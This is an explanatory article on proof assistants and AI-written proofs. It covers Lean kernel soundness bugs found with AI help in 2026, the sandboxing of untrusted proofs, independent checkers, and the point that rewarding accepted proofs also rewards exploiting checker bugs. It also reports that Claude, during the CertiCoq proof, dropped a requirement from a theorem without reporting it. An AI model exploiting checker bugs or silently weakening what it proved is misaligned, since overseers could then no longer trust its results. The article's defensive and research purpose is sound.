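The type on the second line is the interface, which pairs a function with a proof that it keeps the total within 100. Later proofs can use only that guarantee, so the author can replace `gate` with a stricter gate without breaking them, as long as the new gate has a proof of the same property. This restriction on proofs doesn't affect the running program, because the compiler still uses the real function.

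However, nobody can now prove that `sealedGate` lets a payment of 30 through, because a gate that refuses everything would fit the same interface. Before sealing a definition, authors therefore have to predict which facts others will need and include them in the interface.

Controlled unfolding is a compromise that researchers have built into an experimental proof assistant. Definitions are sealed by default, and each new definition or proof lists the ones it needs to unfold. Unfolding a definition also unfolds any that it lists. For example, a proof that unfolds the function for joining two vectors also unfolds addition, because the type of the joined vector contains a sum. Readers can see from these lists which proofs depend on how `gate` is defined, and the author doesn't have to predict every useful fact in advance.

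Hiding a definition makes proofs easier to maintain and limits how much a reviewer has to reread after a change, but it does not prevent contradictions.

### Definitions that prove nothing new

Ideally, a definition is only an abbreviation. If you replace `gate` by its `if` expression throughout a proof, you get a longer proof that doesn't mention `gate`. Any statement that doesn't mention `gate` and can be proved with the definition can therefore also be proved without it. Logicians call such a definition conservative. If all definitions are conservative, they can't introduce a contradiction, because any proof of `False` that used them could be turned into one that didn't.

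Kunčar and Popescu (2018) proved this for higher-order logic in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL*. The difficult part was the definition of new types. A user defines one by giving a condition on an existing type, such as "a natural number below 3", and proving that something meets it. The logic has no expression for "the type of numbers below 3", so nothing can replace the new type's name. Kunčar and Popescu instead rewrote the statements, so that "every x in the new type" becomes "every natural number x that is below 3". They showed that any mixture of such type definitions and ordinary definitions is conservative over the original logic. The result also covers Isabelle's more flexible version, in which one name can have different definitions at different types. That version had needed a repair after people found contradictions.

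The qualifier "over the original logic" matters because a definition that is safe there can contradict an added axiom. Kunčar and Popescu discuss an axiom that no type has exactly three members. It is consistent with the original logic, because that logic can be interpreted so that every finite type has a power of two as its size. But adding the axiom and then defining the type of numbers below 3 makes `False` provable.

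In Lean, an ordinary `def` is an abbreviation, but a new inductive type adds to the logic, with its own constructors and recursor. Lean therefore depends on the positivity and level rules to keep the logic consistent. Isabelle, by contrast, translates a recursive data type into simpler definitions and proves its properties as theorems. An error in the translation might make a correct definition fail, but it couldn't introduce a contradiction unless the kernel also had an error.

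### Axioms, audits and `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. A user can write `axiom anything : ∀ P : Prop, P`, which makes every statement provable. Few people would write that by accident, but a plausible axiom can have the same effect. A hash function turns a message of any length into, say, a 256-bit number, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two messages with the same hash. Someone modelling a secure log might therefore add the axiom that different messages always have different hashes. But there are infinitely many messages and only $2^{256}$ hashes, so one can prove that two different messages share a hash. The axiom contradicts this, so every statement about the log becomes provable, including false ones.

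Such an assumption is better stated as a condition of the theorem that needs it. The theorem is still worthless if the condition is false, but readers can see the condition in the statement, and other theorems are unaffected. De Bruijn similarly preferred assumptions to axioms because an author can discard an assumption later but can't remove an axiom without starting a new book.

Lean's library uses three standard axioms.

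| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| `propext` | If two statements imply each other, they are equal. |
| `Quot.sound` | If someone builds a new type by treating related things as the same, related things really are equal in it. The fractions 1/2 and 2/4 become one number, for example. |
| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, one can pick a member, even without a method for finding it. |

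Together, these axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians take for granted. `Classical.choice` picks a member of a nonempty type but gives no way to compute it, so a function that uses it to produce its result can't run as a program.

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used only by earlier theorems its proof cites. De Bruijn had already named this in his 1980 survey as something a machine could do with a formal text. The list often includes some or all of Lean's three standard axioms. Any other axiom needs an explanation. According to *Type Theory*, Lean itself declares four more. One is `sorryAx`, and the other three let a proof rely on compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

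`sorryAx` comes from `sorry`, a placeholder that a user can write in place of any proof:

```lean
theorem gate8_exact (t r : UInt8) (h : t ≤ 100) :
    (gate8 t r).toNat = gate t.toNat r.toNat := by
  sorry
```

This theorem claims that the 8-bit gate always gives the same number as the original. It is false, since for a total of 80 and a request of 200, the 8-bit gate gives 24 and the original gives 80. Lean still accepts it, with a warning. Placeholders are useful while a proof is being written, because an author can check that the main argument works before filling in the smaller steps. But somebody may later use `gate8_exact` to prove another theorem, whose own proof looks complete. The audit reveals this, because `sorryAx` appears in the list for the later theorem too.

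Anyone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI system should therefore run the audit and investigate every axiom beyond the standard three. In Rocq, a reviewer should also search for switched-off checks, since an author can declare an inductive type with the positivity or universe check bypassed. The audit doesn't list the conditions in the theorem's own statement or show whether an unfamiliar axiom is consistent with the others. No program can decide consistency in every case.

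## How a kernel checks a proof, and how checkers have failed

An axiom audit is useful only if the kernel was right to accept the proof. A soundness bug is an error in a checker that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, and such a proof can pass the audit using only the standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed a series of these bugs in the summer of 2026, at least five of which AI systems had helped find.

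### From script to verdict

To prove a Lean theorem, an AI system usually writes a script of tactics, like the one for `gate_le`. The kernel never processes this script. A much larger program, the elaborator, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. For instance, it turns `t + r ≤ 100` into

```lean
@LE.le Nat instLENat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) t r)
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 100 (instOfNatNat 100))
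```

The elaborator has inferred that `t` and `r` are natural numbers and selected the addition and comparison for natural numbers. For the similar text in `gate8`, it would select 8-bit addition.

The elaborator outputs the proof term, which spells out every step. In Breitner's (2026) discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson counts 572 lines in the file for a one-step theorem about adding natural numbers, including the definitions the theorem uses.

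The kernel works out the type of this term from the inside, mostly by three rules:

- For a name such as `gate_le`, it looks up the type it recorded when it accepted that theorem.
- For a function `fun x => b`, it notes the type of `x` and then checks `b`.
- For an application `f a`, it checks that `f` is a function and that the type of `a` equals the input type of `f`.

Finally, the kernel compares the type of the whole term with the theorem's statement. One such term is `gate_le 30 50 (gate_le 0 30 h₀)` from the spending gate, where `h₀` is a proof that 0 ≤ 100.

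1. The kernel looks up `gate_le`. It takes a total `t`, a request `r` and a proof of `t ≤ 100`, and returns a proof of `gate t r ≤ 100`.
2. Here `t` is 30 and `r` is 50, so the next argument has to be a proof of `30 ≤ 100`.
3. The argument is `gate_le 0 30 h₀`, which is a proof of `gate 0 30 ≤ 100`.
4. That is a different expression from `30 ≤ 100`, so the kernel computes. It unfolds `gate`, finds that 0 + 30 is at most 100, and gets 30. The two types are definitionally equal, and the argument fits.
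5. The whole term is therefore a proof of `gate 30 50 ≤ 100`.

If the AI system had supplied `h₀` itself as the last argument, the kernel would have compared `30 ≤ 100` with `0 ≤ 100` and rejected the term. The statement `30 ≤ 100` is true, but `h₀` doesn't prove it.

Step 4 needs the most care. If the kernel ever treated `0 = 0` and `0 = 1` as the same type, a proof of the first would also prove the second, and every statement would follow. The kernel also has to decide whether to accept new definitions. For an inductive type, it checks positivity and universe levels and constructs the recursor. An error in the recursor can be as damaging as an error in comparing types.

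Errors outside the kernel are mostly harmless. One of Lean's automatic tactics, `grind`, could mistake two forms of the same number for different numbers, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*. In one case it built a proof on that mistake, and the kernel rejected the proof. The exception is an error in the theorem's statement, which the elaborator also translates. If the elaborator picks the wrong addition operation there, the kernel will correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

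### Proof terms and protected theorems

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs that keep the trusted part of a proof assistant small. Under the de Bruijn criterion, which Rocq and Lean satisfy, the system stores the complete low-level proof so that a separate program can check it. People who distrust the proof assistant can write their own checker, and then they only have to trust that checker and the logic.

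Robin Milner arrived at the LCF architecture because of a shortage of memory. In 1972 his proof assistant Stanford LCF stored its proofs, which easily filled a computer with little more than 1 MB that dozens of researchers shared. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Since nobody could then check a proof afterwards, the system had to make it impossible to create a theorem without proving it. Milner used a protected type, roughly like this:

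```sml
type thm
val refl : term -> thm
val mp   : thm -> thm -> thm
```

The first line declares `thm`, the type of theorems, without revealing how the program represents them. `refl` takes an expression `a` and returns the theorem `a = a`. `mp` takes the theorem that P implies Q and the theorem P, and returns the theorem Q. Each of the logic's other rules has a similar function. The programming language's type checker prevents code outside this module from making a `thm` any other way. However complicated a tactic is, it has to call these functions to produce a theorem. Isabelle works this way.

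The LCF design saves memory, but it leaves no record of the proof for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. The de Bruijn design leaves a record that can be very large, though Paulson notes that Rocq's users have many tricks for keeping it small. When an AI system writes the proof, the record seems worth the space, because a checker can go through it on another computer after the AI system's own code has stopped running.

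Paulson also wants proofs that people can read, as a safeguard. A readable proof can persuade someone who doesn't trust computers, and it can expose a wrong definition, because the steps then don't go as the reader expects. This is a good argument for proofs of ordinary length, but few people will read one that is millions of lines long.

In the same essay, Paulson considers a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. He thought it seemed paranoid to build a proof assistant to withstand such attacks. Four years later, Lean's developers recommend such protection for some AI-written proofs.

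### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI system can fall into this category without intending to deceive. If its training rewards accepted proofs, it also rewards proofs that the kernel accepts because of a bug.

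The guide sets out four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Two check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem. |
| Axiom audit | It exposes placeholders and extra axioms, including those in earlier theorems. |
| `lean4checker` | It replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches programs that added a theorem without a check. |
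| Comparator | It isolates the author's code, compares the statement with a trusted copy and can use a second checker. |

Isolation is necessary because tactics are programs, and a Lean file can define new ones. Compiling a stranger's proof therefore runs the stranger's code, which could alter the checker or the statement being proved. Lean's developers built comparator for a mathematics competition between AI systems. *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes how it works.

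1. A person writes a challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. For the spending gate, it would contain `gate`, `run` and the statement of `run_le`.
2. Comparator compiles the AI system's solution in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts which files the code can change.
3. An exporter writes the resulting definitions and proof terms to a file.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in the challenge and the solution.
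5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It runs the exported proofs through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through a second checker called nanoda.

The fourth step would catch a solution that proves `run_le` about some other `gate`, such as one that refuses every request.

The exported file is safer to read than Lean's compiled files. The compiled files load directly into memory, so an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it. Nobody has to trust the exporter either. *Export format* explains that the external checker examines the file's contents and prints the theorems back for the user to read.

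The user still has to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code and at least one of the checkers. Comparator's recommended command already includes a guard against a sandbox vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix. The challenge file also has to express what its author meant, and comparator can't help much if the file leaves a definition for the solution to fill in. For example, someone might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false". A solution could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, so a person has to look at the answer.

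### Other checkers for the same proofs

An independent checker is a separately written program that rechecks the same proof terms. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, lists the small kernel and the possibility of independent checking among Lean's basic features in *The State of Lean* (2026). The main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, the first complete one for the current Lean apart from the official C++ kernel. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the C++ kernel. It is less independent than nanoda. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

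In January 2026 Breitner, one of Lean's developers, announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of such programs. It runs each checker on exported proofs whose status is known, and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. By late November it listed 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The tests consisted of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases in which either answer was acceptable. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel accepted all 150 valid ones, nanoda 148 and lean4lean 143.

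A second check takes little computation. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest checker took 63 seconds.

There have been fewer than 36 independent attempts, because some of the 36 entries are variants of the same program, such as a version that runs in a web browser. Another checker that has taken part, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda. Kiota is a new program and, according to its description, is not based on nanoda.

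### Solvers and compiled code

Tools built on a solver such as Z3 normally give the user no proof term to check, so the user has to trust the translation of the program and its specification into a formula, and all of the solver's search code. That code is far larger than a proof assistant's kernel and changes as its developers make it faster.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic also hands questions about fixed-size numbers, like those in `gate8`, to a solver, but the solver returns a certificate with its answer. A checker that has itself been proved correct then checks the certificate. This checker runs as compiled code for speed, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

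Normally Lean's kernel evaluates an expression by unfolding definitions, which can be slow. Users can instead ask for native evaluation, in which Lean compiles the expression, runs it and records the result as an axiom. Independent checkers can't verify such a step because they don't have the compiler. The user also has to trust every faster program that a library substitutes for a definition. *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that any mismatch between the program and the definition can yield an invalid proof.

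The security company Trail of Bits found one such mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. For a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction.

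The error was outside the kernel. As with `gate` and `gate8`, the definition in the logic and the program that ran were different functions. The axiom audit also exposed it, by listing an axiom for the native evaluation beside the standard three. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the wrong result within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Users received the patch in Lean 4.34.0.

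### The kernel errors of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found proofs of `False` in Rocq and in two Lean checkers. Several discoveries in Lean's official kernel followed that summer.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these errors with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel should check that a definition's value contains no leftover variables, meaning names that nothing in the definition introduces. It did this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for definitions sealed with `opaque`. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the error. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, and comparator was unaffected.

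The next error attracted much more attention because it produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof of the opposite, produced with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from De Moura's account of what had gone wrong.

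The error concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node has a list of subtrees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees", then checks the auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its constructors' fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared in the translation and the kernel never checked it. An author could put a meaningless term there and use it to prove `False`. Lean's elaborator would have caught the term, but a program can bypass the elaborator and send a declaration straight to the kernel.

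On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. An hour later Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check those parameters, and they released it that day in Lean 4.32.2.

This error survived export, so comparator gave no protection when it used only the official kernel. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated error. Nanoda did check the parameter, but when a term extracted a field from a structure, it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The AI-assisted proof had such a term in the place that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda error, and the current version had a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggests that models had become strong enough to find an error like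 the one in the official kernel.

Paulson responded in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* without gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. His question is fair, because Lean's kernel handles nested types itself, while Isabelle translates recursive types into simpler definitions outside its kernel. De Bruijn's argument for a weak framework looks stronger now that several of the summer's errors have involved inductive types.

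Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed several more errors, one of which also survived export. The kernel had failed to recognize that some universe-level expressions can amount to `Prop`, the level to which Lean's special rules for proofs apply. Nanoda would have caught this error.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which the company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes them and their fixes.

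- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it also treated a and c as equal. The conclusion is correct, but the kernel's direct comparison of a and c might have failed, so its answer depended on which questions had come before. A crafted proof used this to create a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed. The kernel now records only the pairs it has compared.
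- When the kernel couldn't work out whether something was a statement, it assumed that it wasn't, and skipped the rule against extracting data from proofs. It now rejects such a term.
- Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, counts the references to each object in 32 bits. Much as in `gate8`, the count could wrap around, after which the program could free memory that was still in use. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. The runtime now freezes an object whose count overflows.

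### Whether independent checkers fail together

The usual argument for a second checker is a calculation. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated. Both then accept the same faulty proof with probability

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This is reasonable for accidents, because an honest mistake would have to trigger a flaw in both programs. The errors described above posed little danger to honest authors anyway, since each required a deliberately constructed input or a program that dealt with the kernel directly. Someone writing an ordinary proof has much more reason to worry about whether they stated the theorem correctly.

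The checkers' probabilities of failure can't simply be multiplied when a capable prover searches for errors. The prover needs only one invalid proof that both checkers accept, so what matters is how much work it takes to find one. That work is roughly the sum of the work for each checker. If finding an error takes a week in each, finding both takes about two weeks.

The prover must also fit both errors into one proof. This can be hard, because a term that exploits a bug in one checker will normally make the other reject the whole proof. It was possible for the Collatz disproof because the official kernel skipped part of the term, so that part could contain whatever nanoda would accept. A second checker still makes an attack harder, but by much less than one would expect from the one-in-a-million figure.

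De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. Selsam's reports soon included a counterexample. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that exploited the confusion over what counts as a statement, so the same trick worked on both checkers that comparator supports.

Independently written checkers can share errors because their authors work from the same source. In February 2026 Breitner acknowledged that it was unclear what an external checker should do, and whether its specification was simply the official kernel with all its quirks. An author who consults the official kernel to settle a doubtful case may copy its mistake. Checkers can also share errors because some parts of the logic are hard for everyone. Nine of the arena's 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and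 six of the nine accepted the same one, which involves the recursor of a nested inductive type. Those six include two pairs of related programs, but they are written in five languages. If errors were spread at random, so many checkers would rarely accept the same invalid proof.

A checker's ancestry is only a rough guide to which errors it has. Lean4lean, whose code comes from the official kernel, shared the Collatz error, but current nanoda did not. Nanoda apparently did have the error about what counts as a statement, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean is free of it. Anyone who required current versions of the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda to all accept a proof would probably have rejected both proofs.

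AI also helps the people who repair checkers. All of these errors became public because somebody reported them, and a kernel of about 8,000 lines should contain a limited number of errors. But we can't tell from the reports how many errors people or AI systems have found and not disclosed.

### Making checkers harder to fool

The easiest precaution is to use current versions of the checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. The arena has since made the Collatz error a permanent test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* records that the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject the bad proof, while Lean 4.28.0 accepts it. The de Bruijn design helps here, because anyone who has stored a proof term can recheck it after each repair to a checker.

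Running the check in isolation stops a different class of attack, in which the proof author's code has to share a process with the kernel. Comparator always keeps the two separate, so its users were safe from Hulin's error. Isolation doesn't help against errors such as the Collatz one, where the harmful part is in the exported proof itself.

More varied checkers do help against those. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent implementations, and variety in the underlying technology matters as well as in authorship. The overflowing reference count, for example, affected only checkers built on Lean's runtime, so it did not affect nanoda. But Lean4lean failed to accept seven of the arena's valid proofs, so if every checker had to agree, some correct proofs would need extra work or a person to decide which checker was wrong.

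Since version 4.34.0, Lean's kernel has also type-checked the recursors it generates and confirmed that each computation rule returns a result of the right type. A second piece of code can therefore catch an error in constructing a recursor.

The most thorough answer is to prove the kernel correct. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025) reviews progress on this. Candle, a kernel for HOL Light, has such a proof. HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, and its logic is nearly the same as Isabelle's. At the time, nobody had an equivalent for dependent type theory, despite 30 years of work. Kernels for dependent type theory are fairly small, but they rely on many properties of the logic that are very laborious to prove. The MetaRocq project, which proves such properties for Rocq, had passed 200,000 lines, about as long as the seL4 proof, and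 its account of the logic was still far from complete.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean, the corresponding effort for Lean, is a checker written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean. Carneiro has formalized Lean's logic abstractly, proved some theorems about that logic, and used both to prove parts of the kernel correct. The checker is complete and in use, but its verification is unfinished.

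Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stands in the way of a full correctness proof inside the same system, so Lennon-Bertrand separates what is needed from what would be nice to have. A perfect checker has three properties:

- If it answers yes, the answer is right.
- If it answers no, the answer is right.
- It always finishes.

Only the first property is essential for safety. A checker that wrongly rejects a proof or runs forever is a nuisance, but it doesn't certify anything false. The third property runs into Gödel's theorem.

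Lennon-Bertrand shows that, for the part of the kernel that compares types, the first property follows from a modest fact about the logic. If two function types are equal, their input types must be equal and so must their output types. The same must hold for the other ways of building types, and types of different kinds, such as a function type and `Nat`, must never be equal. Without this fact, a checker could replace a function's type with an equal one that has a different input type, and then allow an argument the function can't handle.

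Lennon-Bertrand verified two such comparison algorithms in Rocq, one of them close to those in Lean and Rocq, by adding about 10,000 lines to an existing project. This suggests that a useful guarantee is attainable without proving the whole logic consistent. But the verified version covers a small type theory with a fixed list of types, including natural numbers and equality. Users can't declare their own inductive types, and the Collatz error was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles those declarations.

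Even a finished proof about a kernel's source code would guarantee correct results only if the software and hardware beneath it ran that code correctly. Lean4lean runs on Lean's runtime, so a proof that its algorithm is correct would not have ruled out the overflowing reference count.

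## How AI systems write the proofs

An AI system can make thousands of mistakes while searching for a proof without making the result less reliable, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

### From a failed attempt to a finished proof

Suppose an AI agent has to prove that the spending gate keeps the total within 100 when it starts from 0:

```lean
theorem spend_le (rs : List Nat) : run 0 rs ≤ 100
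```

The agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run Lean. Its work might go like this:

1. It reads the definitions of `run` and `gate` and searches the library for useful theorems.
2. It tries induction on the list. The empty list is easy. For a list that starts with `r`, Lean displays a known fact and, after the `⊢`, the remaining goal:

```lean
ih : run 0 rs ≤ 100
⊢ run (gate 0 r) rs ≤ 100
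```

3. The induction hypothesis `ih` doesn't fit, because the total is now `gate 0 r`. The agent therefore proposes the more general `run_le`.
4. To prove `run_le`, it needs to know that a single request can't push the total over 100. It states this as a lemma, `gate_le`, with `sorry` as a temporary proof, and checks that `run_le` follows.
5. It proves `gate_le`. If it gets a name wrong or picks an unsuitable tactic, it reads Lean's error message and edits the line.
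6. The original theorem now follows from `run_le rs 0 (by decide)`, where `by decide` proves that 0 ≤ 100.

If the agent can't prove a lemma, it can split the lemma into smaller ones or look for a counterexample.

In 2025 the best model on Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, completed 3.6% of the proofs. In May 2026 Yao reported that GPT-5.4 had solved 95.0% of 423 tasks from a different Lean benchmark, writing both the program and the proof, so the two figures don't measure progress on Verina. Yao's agent could also search Lean's mathematics library and call the model up to 50 times per task, and Yao found that models did much better when run in a loop like this. A variant that branched to try several approaches solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest ones.

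### Training on the checker's verdict

The checker can also help train a model. Let $r(s,p)$ be 1 if the checker accepts $p$ as a proof of the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[r(s,p)\bigr]$$

which is how often the checker accepts the model's proof of a randomly chosen training statement. If the model writes eight proofs of a statement and the checker accepts two, training makes proofs like those two more likely. Nobody has to grade the attempts. If all eight fail, though, the model learns nothing from them, so the training statements can't all be too hard.

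Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of training with a search over possible proof steps. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yao contrasts AlphaProof's approach with a newer one that gives a general-purpose model access to Lean's tools without further training. The large proofs described below came from general-purpose models.

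The reward depends only on acceptance. A long, repetitive proof earns as much as a short one that a person could learn from.

### A compiler, a garbage collector and a borrow checker

CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq, and much of it has a correctness proof in Rocq. One of its steps gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f (g x)` becomes "let `y` be `g x`, then compute `f y`". *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that this step preserves a program's result.

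Human experts had spent several months on the proof of a closely related step. Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to finish an abandoned 1,200-line attempt at the new proof, but Claude repeated itself without making progress. Paraskevopoulou then told it to start again and follow the finished proof of the related step.

Claude began with the theorem statements. Like `spend_le`, the main one was too narrow for the induction to work, and Claude corrected it after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out. It then worked through 13 cases, leaving placeholders and helper lemmas to prove later. Two of the placeholders depended on a false assumption that certain variables were always different, and Claude repaired this. Claude had the most trouble with the part that should have been easiest. It copied the old proof and tried to fix the errors one by one, until Paraskevopoulou corrected two tactics by hand.

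The finished proof has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the proof it was modeled on. It took about 96 hours, during which Claude was active for 62.6 hours, ran the checker or a build 872 times and received 114 prompts. The proof covers only programs that terminate. The old method can cover the others only if the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the original, and Claude found a counterexample that takes three steps before compilation and two after. Claude had earlier dropped this requirement from the theorem without reporting the change.

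CertiGC is a garbage collector, a program that frees memory another program no longer needs. It sorts objects by age and can collect the young ones separately. Its original proof assumed that old objects never point to younger ones, which was true as long as programs couldn't change an object after creating it. When programs can change objects, an old object may hold the only pointer to a young one, and a collector that doesn't check old objects for pointers would discard an object still in use. The new version therefore records every pointer from an old object to a younger one.

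Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, used OpenAI's Codex to repair the proof. The main difficulty was finding a new invariant, a property that stays true while the program runs. Codex proposed that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is recorded. Wang then had to judge whether this was the right requirement for the garbage collector or just a convenient one for the proof.

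The work took 12 calendar days, 415 prompts and 59.3 hours of activity by Codex. Codex could inspect the open goals directly, which Claude could not do in the CertiCoq project. Wang thinks this made each iteration faster but did not time it. People had been preparing the new version since November 2024, so the 12 days cover only the last part of the project.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the assumption from the original human proof. That assumption excluded exactly the behaviour that the new collector was meant to handle.

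The largest of the three proofs concerns Move, a programming language for contracts that control financial assets on a blockchain. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the checker and proves in Lean that the programs it accepts never use such a reference. One researcher, Ilya Sergey, produced the proof's 39,000 lines with Claude in 27 working days, starting from typing rules on paper.

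The invariant for this proof has 35 clauses. When a case failed, Claude proposed additions, and Sergey accepted, reworded or rejected them. Most of the final clauses came from Claude. Claude did worse when a statement needed a new idea. For example, it tried to show that writing through one reference leaves the others valid by proving that all references that exist at the same time are connected, which is false. The proof that worked relied on the old and new values having the same type, so that any path into the old value also exists in the new one.

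This argument failed for types with several variants, whose fields may differ. Sergey fixed this by representing each value with the fields of every variant, so that its structure never changes. Claude was much better at carrying a known change through the proof, such as adding support for vectors, which affected more than 30 files and took one day.

Nowacki and colleagues estimate that the work would traditionally have taken a person-year, while a presentation by Lean (2026) gives 5 to 6 months. Both figures are estimates because nobody did the same work without AI.

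### Many agents and one graph of lemmas

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session exceeds the limit, the software replaces earlier text with a summary. This happened 101 times during the CertiCoq proof, and Claude sometimes lost track of what it had been doing. Larger projects need a record outside any one agent's memory.

Several agents can work on the same files. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, none of them written by a person. In larger projects, agents interfere with each other's edits, and one change can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it.

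*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that avoids this by storing statements separately from proofs. Once an agent has posted a statement, nobody can edit it. Other agents can prove it, disprove it or use it in their own proofs before it is proved. For example, one agent could post `gate_le` and prove `run_le` from it while another works on `gate_le`. Once the second agent proves `gate_le`, the platform marks `run_le` as proved too.

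The result is a graph in which every theorem points to the lemmas it uses. The graph must not contain a cycle. If the proof of `run_le` used `gate_le` and the proof of `gate_le` used `run_le`, each proof would be valid given the other theorem, but neither theorem would be proved.

Agents also correct each other. In one project, an agent based its argument on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

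Contributors used six agents and two consumer subscriptions to turn a textbook into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days. Chen and colleagues put the cost at $400. An earlier project used 30,000 agent runs to produce 130,000 lines from another textbook, for an estimated $100,000. The comparison overstates the platform's savings, because subscription prices may not reflect the cost of the computing and the newer project used stronger models.

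### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic tried several times to have Claude agents translate a proof of the theorem into Lean, but the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, where dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days in August 2026, producing about six billion output tokens. Material from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

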